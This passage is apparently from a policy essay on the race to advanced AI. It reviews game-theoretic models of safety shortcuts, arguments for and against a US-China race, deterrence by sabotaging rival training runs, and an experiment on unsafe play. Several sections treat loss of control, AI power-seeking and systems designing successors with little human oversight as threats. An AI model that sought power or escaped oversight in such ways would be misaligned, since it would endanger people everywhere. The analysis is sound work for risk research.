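The parameter *m* measures how decisive the race is. At *m* = 0 the winner is random, so nobody gains by skimping on safety. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's. Risk is generally higher in more decisive races. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plotted example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that it is safer, because states that discover a wide gap compete less hard, and luck weakens the incentive to compete when the gap is narrow. Uncertainty also helps in Roussel and colleagues' model. When states are moderately unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, they have good reason to pause under a wider range of conditions than when they are confident.

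Two models have different implications for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that when enmity is high or capability matters a lot, outsiders might encourage teams to keep their knowledge secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder. They assume that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result. The longer progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices and responds, and the more tempting it is to break a tacit truce.

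The models disagree because they treat timing differently. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use information only to decide how far to cut it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose their speed at every moment, so a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same. AI companies revise their plans constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better for now. Armstrong's would fit better near the end of the race, when there may be no time left to respond.

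### Safer technology, less careful racers

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that can wait until a dangerous technology is better understood, which nobody in Armstrong's model can do. The states learn about the technology over time and move, partly by chance, through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. At the top level, it can deploy without risk. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by *e*, which is always less than 1.

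In one example, a state at the second level leads a state at the first, and *e* is 0.3. Deploying a version one level below what a state knows carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the risk of deploying the most powerful version is below about 17%, both states deploy it at once. From 17% to about 20%, the laggard can hold off. Above 20%, the leader can hold off too. The states then deploy only the safer version, and only if the laggard catches up.

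Now suppose that engineers cut the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%. If we work through the example with the success rates that Stafford and colleagues use, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because the lower risk leads both states to stop waiting. This is risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it less carefully. These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available to them.

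The effect stops once the risk falls below 17%, because both states are already deploying everything they can and any further improvement only reduces the danger. Bitter rivals reach that point at higher levels of risk because they are less willing to wait. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between moderate rivals than between enemies.

In Armstrong's model, by contrast, better safety techniques always help. If precautions slow teams down half as much, the effect is the same as doubling μ, which takes two teams with *e* = 1 from a safety level of 0.5 to full safety. Those teams were not withholding a system because of its danger, so a better technique could not lead them to release one. A new technique is therefore most likely to backfire when developers are withholding a system because of the danger that the technique reduces. If they would release the system anyway, the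 technique is almost entirely beneficial.

Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong about close races. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when capabilities are public, a dead heat is the most dangerous case. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the danger depends on the laggard. A laggard that is far behind gives up, and one that does not greatly mind losing waits. A capable laggard that hates its rival takes the risk of cutting corners because that is its only chance of winning, but it becomes more careful if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is just far enough behind to think about cheating. Their model has only three levels of knowledge, so it cannot be used to calculate how large a lead is dangerous in months or test scores. Still, its results count against the common assumption that a country makes the race safer by pulling further ahead.

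### Developers who copy success

The players in these models work out their best choice. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) make the less demanding assumption that developers imitate whoever is doing well. They simulated a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and race through a fixed number of steps to a final prize, earning a little at each step. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips them and moves at a higher speed, *v*, but has a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. A third type starts out safe and then copies its opponent's last move.

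In a short race, the prize is worth far more than anything earned on the way, so only the prize needs counting. Two safe developers get half of it each. Two unsafe ones also get half each, *v* times as fast, but keep it only with probability 1 − *r*. Per unit of time, the comparison is ½ against ½*v*(1 − *r*). Both developers are better off safe when

*r* > 1 − 1/*v*

Whether safe behaviour spreads is another matter. A safe developer gets ½ against a safe opponent and almost nothing against an unsafe one, who finishes first. An unsafe developer gets *v*(1 − *r*) against a safe opponent, because it takes the whole prize, and ½*v*(1 − *r*) against an unsafe one. If the two kinds of opponent are equally common, safety does better on average only when ½ is greater than 1½*v*(1 − *r*), or

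*r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

With *v* = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose to act safely on their own, so regulation adds little. Below 33%, they take risks and gain from them on average, so requiring safety would only slow useful work. Between the thresholds, they would all be better off acting safely, but imitation leads them to act unsafely. Han and colleagues think regulating a short race helps in this range. The range widens when more than two developers race, because it is more likely that at least one will act unsafely and win.

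Retaliation does not change these thresholds, because a developer that copies its rival is already a step behind when it responds, and whoever finishes first wins the whole prize.

In a long race, the prize is so distant that developers depend on what they earn along the way. Safe and copying developers then do well, especially if customers are likely to find out about unsafe work and refuse to buy it. If setbacks and exposure are both unlikely enough, developers can be more careful than is good for them. Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would sometimes raise welfare.

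That advice depends on their measure of welfare, the average payoff of the racers, which leaves out bystanders. A developer also never loses more in a setback than it has earned, which is why a 30% chance of one can look acceptable. If each setback also did outsiders ten times as much harm as it did the developer, the level of risk at which everyone should prefer safety in the example above would fall from 33% to 3%. Han and colleagues tried spreading the setback among the racers, and the short-race results held, but this still leaves out people outside the race, who are the most at risk from a serious AI accident.

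Their list of strategies also omits a developer that starts unsafe and then copies its opponent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds this strategy, partly to explain why people in its experiment took more risks when they were behind. In the version of the model where developers copy success most reliably, a developer that is always unsafe does best when the maximum risk of a setback is 10%. At 60%, the new strategy does best, taking an early lead and then behaving only as safely as its opponent. At 90%, the developer that starts safe and then copies its opponent does best.

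### More companies, more money

In Armstrong's simplest case, five teams are more dangerous than two. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same effect in a model of AI firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger proportion goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

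They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the firms still race, even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita is dean, that a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about their own products but keep building them. Their warnings, and any calls for regulation that binds everyone, may be sincere.

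The critical number also matters for compute policy. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, they can spend some of the extra resources on safety, so limiting access to chips might do harm. Dziuda suggests having fewer competitors with more support, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a cautious public project could also help. A firm can sometimes gain by committing to caution if its rivals believe the commitment, because they will then slow down too.

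Having fewer competitors concentrates power, so in this model Leo XIV's aim of ending monopolistic control conflicts with his aim of slowing the race.

More competition does not always mean a faster race. Fernández Domingos and Han cite 2005 work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who described an inverted U, in which innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. Evenly matched companies innovate to get ahead of their rivals, but a company that is behind may stop trying if competition would leave it little profit even after it caught up. Aghion and colleagues studied ordinary industries and measured innovation, not safety. Still, their work supports Stafford and colleagues' idea that companies far behind give up, and it suggests that a crowded field with a clear leader could race less intensely than the number of companies implies.

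*Racing to the Precipice* also includes an exception in which extra teams can reduce the danger. This can happen when teams know only their own capability and μ is large, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. The effect is tiny. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

### If the race has no single winner

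Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the first AI matters. In their model, the losers never deploy anything, so their carelessness harms nobody. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption by making the technology's overall safety a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's.

Both states then become less careful, because part of the benefit from a state's precautions now comes when its rival wins, and a hostile state puts little value on a rival's safe victory. Suppose the two states' safety levels count equally, and take Armstrong's case of two teams with no information and μ = 1. With enmity at 1, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. With enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 25%. Since several companies sell frontier models at the same time, the single-winner assumption probably makes Armstrong's results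 too optimistic on this point.

In other ways it makes them too pessimistic. If the runner-up keeps a good share of the market, losing is less bad, and *e* is lower. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no winner. As long as no disaster happens, each of its two firms earns profits that rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm passes a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and rises at a steady rate.

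Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced and by 5% if both kept to the threshold, and racing carries a constant risk. Keeping to the threshold is then worth more to both firms if that risk exceeds 5% a year. They may still race, because each wants to be ahead. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but the bad outcome remains possible even if that research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

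A shared disaster restrains the firms in that model because the leader can reduce the danger by stopping. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result, in which competitors race however large the catastrophe would be. If a disaster would hurt a developer equally whoever caused it, and the rival is about to run the same risk anyway, the developer faces the same danger whether it races or stops, so the danger does not affect its choice. The result depends on whether one side's restraint lowers the total risk, which it clearly does if the rival is years behind or would slow down in response, but does much less if the rival is a month behind and will not stop.

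The research organisation RAND modelled the same choice for states weighing the advantage of reaching AGI first against the danger, and its analysis suggests incentives will keep favouring acceleration. Roussel and colleagues find a pause more feasible, though not in every case. If a disaster would be bad enough, each state stops whatever the other does. If it would be less severe, each stops only if it trusts the other. In another case, the leader pauses out of fear, but the laggard races on because it sees a small chance of overtaking and does not fear disaster enough to stop.

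### If safety pays, or accidents cost

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that each unit of safety slows a team by one unit of speed. In practice the tradeoff varies. Work that makes a model follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. As Askell and colleagues argued of drug makers, companies can also gain by being careful when customers, regulators and courts punish failure. In Armstrong's model, these benefits would amount to losing less speed for each unit of safety, and halving that loss is enough to make two bitter rivals fully safe. But buyers can only reward safety they can see, and they have little reason to pay to protect strangers. For example, the victims of fake intimate images, a case from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, are mostly not the developer's customers.

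To add liability to the model, suppose that a team whose AI causes a disaster also has to pay a penalty *L*, where a safe win is worth 1. By the same reasoning as before, the teams choose full safety once *L* reaches *ne*/μ − 1. When *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the penalty has to equal the value of a safe win if there are two teams, and four times that value if there are five.

By these numbers, quite an ordinary liability penalty would make two rivals careful. But a company can't pay four times the value of the largest prize in its industry, and after a real catastrophe there might be no court to make it pay anything. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore proposes requiring frontier developers to carry insurance against catastrophic risks. Insurers would then demand minimum precautions before an accident, when the developer still has something to lose. This requirement would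 work only as well as insurers can judge the risk.

### If a competitor is more than one person

Each team in these models has one capability, one level of enmity and one decision, although people within a real developer disagree. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* mentions the safety researchers who resigned from leading laboratories in 2024, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. Their enmity was presumably lower than that of the executives who set the deadlines. A single *e* for the whole company cannot represent both groups, and it leaves out the staff's power to slow the work down or leave.

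States are harder still to treat as one player, because the United States contains several companies that race each other. One analyst could count two countries and another five companies when describing the same events. With *e* = 1 and μ = 1, Armstrong's formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two players and 80% for five.

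## The strategic case for racing and the case against it

Enmity is an assumption of the models in the previous section. Advocates of racing try to justify that enmity by describing what would happen if the other side won. Most of them treat the United States and China as the competitors. The best-known version of their argument is *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024.

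### The case for racing

1. Advanced AI will soon give whoever controls it decisive military and economic power. Aschenbrenner wrote that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance" over those without it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to take over the world.
2. A rival will build it anyway. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, records.
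3. The rival would use it worse. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Dario Amodei, who has since called for a slowdown, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".
4. A lead buys time for safety. Aschenbrenner argued that the country in front could "cash in" part of its lead by putting extra work into alignment, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

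Official statements usually endorse racing without setting out the argument for it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is hard to dispute but is not a reason to enter the race.

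*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that a state races when it makes decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A state can want to be good at AI without racing in this sense. The paper opposes racing but sets out three common arguments for it. First, AI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so delaying it would delay these benefits. Second, alignment research may depend on progress at the frontier, because results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones and because strong systems can do some of the research themselves. If so, a country that slows AI down also slows the work that would make it safe. Third, recursive self-improvement, if it happens, could bring AGI soon and make the advantage of reaching it first decisive.

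### How well the steps hold up

Coming first may not be enough to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels, in which a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the winner needs a long lead, and long leads have been rare. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. A rival can also catch up by training its own model on the leader's outputs or by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security in 2025 at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would keep out the most capable states.

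Aschenbrenner's side can reply that past leads are a poor guide to what would happen under recursive self-improvement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. That is a good reason to value the advantage less, but a government that expected to keep control four times out of five could still think it worth pursuing.

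The claim that a rival will race anyway may become true only because people act on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. If China is still not racing for superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues believe, an American race would give it a reason to start.

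The weakest step in the case for racing is the claim that a lead gives developers time to work on safety, because a lead helps only if the leader is prepared to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its systems stay below the level of capability it knows how to handle. Tests can show that it is getting close to that level, but they are useful only if the developer can then stop. Racing makes it harder to stop, so it reduces the value of the tests.

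Racing also gives researchers less time with each generation of AI. If it doubles the speed of development, they have half as long to study a system, or to use it for safety work, before a more powerful one replaces it. This largely answers the argument that alignment research needs frontier systems, because although it may well need them, it also needs enough time to work with them.

### The triple risk

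Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race to superintelligence into three kinds: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether.

At most one country can win the race, and it may not be the United States. If China is not yet racing, an American sprint could provoke a race that the United States might have avoided and could lose. This argument is much weaker if China will race anyway, since a country that stays out cannot win either.

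War could start in several ways besides the automated decision-making described earlier. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have no good measure of a rival's AI, so both sides may believe they would win. An intruder may have secretly compromised one side's systems before a confrontation begins. States might also fear that AI will find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, or give a rival an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence devised them, but a government that wrongly fears for its nuclear forces may still be quick to use them in a crisis. The race also makes the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

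Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would attack just to stop a rival's AI project. They find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, especially when officials may regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack becomes more likely if the rival's systems are visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and its leaders might take that risk again if the alternative were permanent subordination.

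Rendall and colleagues most fear losing control of AI. That danger comes partly from a race taking time and money away from alignment. It also rises because the least cautious developer can decide for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If five developers independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe to build, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%.

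### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind racing and argues that they make racing dangerous for the racer. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act mainly to survive. For the advantage to be decisive, AI capability would have to leap suddenly, since otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene early. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since otherwise a rival could still threaten to retaliate.

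A rival that believes all this must see an American project as a threat to its survival. Rather than wait, it may choose a limited attack on data centres, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid that risk, each with a drawback. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States has no need to race. The project might stay secret, leaving China nothing to attack, but one this large would be very hard to hide. China might think it can win, which gives it less reason to attack, but then the race is too close for anyone to stop and work on safety.

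This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead long enough to allow time for safety work is also long enough to frighten China. Good security would keep China from stealing the American models and erasing the lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

If these assumptions are true, the danger of losing control of AI is also greater. A system that could overwhelm every rival's armed forces could presumably overwhelm those of the country that built it. If its abilities increase suddenly, engineers will have little time to find out whether the controls that worked on its predecessor still work.

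Even a system that stays under control could defeat the purpose of the race. The company, project leader or part of the security establishment that controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress and the courts that the United States would have over China. Americans who raced to protect democracy would then depend on the goodwill of a few people working quickly and in secret. Leo XIV objects to such concentrated power on moral grounds, and Katzke and Futerman argue that it is also a strategic failure.

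They conclude from these dangers that states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, a state gets 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think a treaty could work even with imperfect verification.

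Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a stag hunt, by adjusting a prisoner's dilemma. They lower the value of both sides racing because of the dangers, and the value of racing alone because victory may not bring dominance. Mutual restraint and racing alone are then worth 3 each, so racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 to account for the benefits of cooperation. They ask readers to consider only the ordering of the numbers, but that ordering depends on this last change. In their model, the dangers of racing are not enough to favor restraint unless cooperation also brings gains of its own.

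The trap also applies only to people who expect a sudden and decisive advantage. A government that just wants its industry and armed forces to stay ahead can avoid it, and Katzke and Futerman thought in 2024 that this was still the dominant aim in American politics. They are also too optimistic about cheating. They argue that rational states would hardly need to enforce a treaty because none would want to break it, but a government may want to if it puts the risk of losing control near zero and thinks it could finish before anyone attacked.

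### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the fear of attack to maintain stability between states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails, because success could let the rival dominate them and failure could mean losing control of the AI. Other states therefore have reason to stop it. They could secretly sabotage the rival's training runs, openly attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If governments expect this response, it should deter them from making such a bid.

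The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to restrain nuclear powers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they ask readers to imagine how Washington might reasonably respond if Beijing were about to build AI that could improve itself.

The threat works only if states can tell when to carry it out. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption, that there is some level of progress outsiders can both detect and interrupt in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that such progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal suggests. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show that the researchers inside have found a better algorithm.

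Sabotage might also fail. Wildeford doubts the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even leading cyber powers have rarely done severe, targeted damage to an adversary, including in wartime. If AI projects become well defended, missiles would be the only option left. A government might then fire on a nuclear power because it wrongly believed a certain building held the most advanced system.

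Deterrence also requires everyone to understand the threat beforehand, and several critics doubt that governments will. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that security officials will know what is at stake, and that a state that let AI design its own successors with little human oversight would alarm even its allies. This is plausible once the process has visibly begun, but less so in the months before, when sabotage would be most useful.

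At best MAIM would buy time. As algorithms and chips improve, a dangerous project will need less computing power and fewer large buildings, so saboteurs will have fewer targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states might train their AI systems to prevail over an adversary, which could encourage the power-seeking that people want to avoid. They do not reject deterrence, partly because racing also makes nuclear escalation more likely and they cannot tell whether deterrence or racing is worse.

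Other strategists want neither a race nor threats of attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand hostile uses of AI, however fast the technology develops and whoever reaches AGI first. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience as part of competing well, because accidents and misuse reduce the benefits a country gets from AI.

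### Where the choice flips

Suppose a government has to choose between racing and holding back. On an illustrative scale, it scores loss of control at -100, a rival's safe victory at -50, and both its own safe victory and mutual restraint at 0, so it wants only to be secure.

If it races, the rival races too. The chance of loss of control is 20%, and otherwise each side is equally likely to win. The expected cost is

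20% × 100 + 80% × ½ × 50 = 40

If it holds back, the rival stops too with probability *q*. A rival that races on alone is in less of a hurry, so the chance of loss of control is 10%. The expected cost is

(1 − *q*) × (10% × 100 + 90% × 50) = 55(1 − *q*)

The two are equal when *q* is about 27%. The government should hold back above that threshold and race below it. The table shows how this threshold changes. In each row, the risk from a rival racing alone is half the risk when both race.

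| Chance of loss of control if both race | Rival's victory costs 20 | Rival's victory costs 50 | Rival's victory costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 21% | 38% | 45% |
| **20%** | 0% | 27% | 40% |
| **40%** | always hold back | 8% | 30% |

Even a government that considers defeat as bad as loss of control should hold back if it thinks the rival is as likely as not to do the same. But if the rival is certain to race, *q* is zero and racing is better in most of the table. Advocates of racing usually have this case in mind, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it unrealistic and take no position on it. The rival's choice also matters in Roussel and colleagues' model. If two equally capable states know fairly well what superintelligence requires and the winner takes everything, their formulas favour a pause when loss of control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, provided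 the rival pauses too. If the rival races, loss of control must be at least 8.9 times as bad.

The flip point for *q* is higher if the government is more confident of winning. With an 80% chance of winning and the other numbers unchanged, it rises from 27% to 49%. The government's belief about its influence on the rival matters even more. The example assumes that the rival always races if the government does. If the rival's decision does not depend on the government's, the flip point rises from 27% to 60%, because the government can now hope to race alone.

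A government that wants dominance for its own sake is harder to restrain. If it values its own victory 50 points above mutual restraint, the flip point in the original example is 64%. Measures that make defeat less harmful make restraint easier. If the kind of resilience Frelinger and Mueller describe reduced the harm from a rival's victory from 50 points to 20, the government could hold back regardless of what it expected the rival to do.

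### Disagreements about facts and about values

The two sides disagree about the chances of losing control, of a rival stopping and of winning the race, and about whether a short lead could bring lasting dominance. These are factual questions, though hard to answer, and evidence from tests, intelligence and diplomacy could in principle narrow the disagreement on all of them.

How bad a rival's victory would be is also partly a factual question, because it depends on what the rival would do with its power, and partly a judgement about what matters. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view.

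Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the choice depends on how bad Chinese dominance would be compared with loss of control. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it abstains there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If Chinese dominance is as bad as loss of control, the United States should build, because 10% is less than 20%. Suppose instead that China's project would carry the same 10% risk and that Chinese dominance would be only 30% as bad as loss of control. If loss of control counts as 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 20% × (10% × 100 + 90% × 30) = 7.4 from abstaining and 10 from building, so the United States should abstain. On these numbers, building becomes the better choice once Chinese dominance is more than about 44% as bad as loss of control.

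How much worse loss of control is than defeat also depends on whose losses a government counts. Human extinction would be a national disaster for the United States, but it would also kill billions of foreigners and prevent all later generations from living. A government that gives those people any weight should see a larger gap between the two outcomes than one that counts only its own citizens.

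The claim that a rival would use its power worse is in large part a prediction about institutions, though it sounds like a statement of values. Most people on both sides of the American debate prefer democracy to dictatorship, but they disagree about whether democracy would survive an American victory. If that victory counted as a loss of 20 points instead of zero because of the danger of tyranny at home, the flip point in the original example would fall from 27% to 13%.

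## Laboratory races, strategy games and expert surveys

Much of the case against racing depends on the prediction that people take more risk when they have a rival. Researchers can test this on volunteers, though only with small prizes and simple choices. Fernández Domingos and Han, whose model of imitating developers appeared earlier, ran such a test online between June 2024 and July 2025 and published the results in July 2026.

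### A race for two pounds

Each participant played a company in a "technological race" against one other participant. The instructions did not mention AI. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

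The players also scored points in each round. Each got 1 if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

At the end of the race, the winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe in a third of the rounds therefore had a 20% chance of losing everything.

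These rules make a single unsafe move extremely tempting. The instructions imply the following expected earnings, in points, for a race of nine rounds:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both players always safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Both players always unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe** | 109 | 103 | 99 |

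Even in the 90% group, one unsafe move could raise a player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99, because half a step was enough to win and one unsafe round in nine carried only a 10% risk. In the terms of Armstrong's model, the players had equal capability, so they could get ahead only by skimping on safety. The experiment therefore shows how people behave in roughly the kind of race that is most dangerous in that model. In the 10% group, two reckless players earned slightly more than two careful ones, so unsafe play there was not a failure to cooperate.

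Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in May 2024, before collecting any data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the predictions failed. From the second round on, both groups played unsafely about 56% of the time. At that rate, a winner's chance of losing everything was about a third in the 60% group and a half in the 90% group.

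They also expected people who were more willing to take risks to play unsafe more often. They measured this willingness by having each participant choose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice did not predict how people raced, and neither did their age, sex or nationality.

The group with a maximum risk of 10% did play unsafe more often, at 64%. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how the others behaved, and they recruited it months later from a rather different population. South Africans made up 67 of its 97 members, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, the difference is not statistically significant.

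### Matching a reckless rival

When the data did not support their main predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han examined how each choice depended on what had just happened in the race. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants using a logistic regression, which estimates how different circumstances change the odds of a choice. In their fullest model, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round had a coefficient of 0.607, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by *e* to the power 0.607, or about 1.8. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would choose the unsafe one about 65% of the time after such a move.

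This is the experiment's best evidence for a race to the bottom, but it is weaker than the single figure suggests. The analysis was exploratory, whereas the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance gives each pair of players its own general level of recklessness. In that regression, the rival's last move raises the odds by only about a third, and the result just misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). Part of the apparent response to the last move may therefore reflect a pattern that the pair settled into early on.

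The evidence about falling behind gave the paper its title, but it is even more fragile. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. That result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and loses significance if the regression omits the player's first-round move. It also depends on the player's own last move, since a lead was associated with slightly *more* unsafe play among players who had just been unsafe. Winners were unsafe more often than losers, as expected in a game where unsafe moves are the way to win.

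Players who were unsafe in the first round tended to remain so, though this association also weakens in the fullest version. A first move cannot be a reply to anything the rival has done. It could come from fear that the rival will hurry or from wanting the prize, the two motives that critics of the AI race disagree about. Fernández Domingos and Han asked participants afterwards to explain their choices in their own words, which might have helped to separate the two motives, but they are leaving those answers out of the public data.

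Every participant had a rival, which is the most serious limitation for judging whether racing causes risk. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger but not the competition. To measure the effect of competition, they would have needed some people to play alone, perhaps for a prize they could win by covering a fixed distance. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the unsafe play was due to the race and how much to the extra points that unsafe moves earned in every round.

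The harm also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt millions of people with no stake in the developer's success. Volunteers might be more careful or less careful if their recklessness could cost a stranger money, and this experiment cannot show which.

The experiment also tested individuals rather than organisations. Participants had two minutes for each decision and could lose a few pounds, while a company has months, along with safety staff who may object to a release and investors who may insist on it. It is hard to know in which direction these differences would change the result. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the paper reports its failed predictions first.

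### Earlier contests

Older experiments do vary the conditions of competition. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise them as showing that people often take bigger risks when a gamble can improve their position relative to others, when they have little chance of winning, or when the winner gets more of the prize. The last finding is the most relevant here, because a prize that goes entirely to the winner makes losing worse, much as enmity does in Armstrong's model. People tend to respond by taking bigger risks, as the model predicts.

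The theory fits the evidence less well when a competitor has a low chance of winning. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a competitor that falls far enough behind gives up, whereas people who are far behind in contests tend to gamble. This is probably because a contestant with no hope of the prize has nothing to lose by gambling, while a state that causes a disaster also suffers from it. An AI company close to bankruptcy may be more like the contestant than the state.

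These studies do not all agree. Risk-taking also varies with the rules of the contest, the gender of the participants and whether they have won or lost before. Few of the experiments let the players' own choices increase the danger over repeated rounds. One of the closest to this is a patent race that Daniel Zizzo published in 2002, in which players competed repeatedly under uncertainty about the technology.

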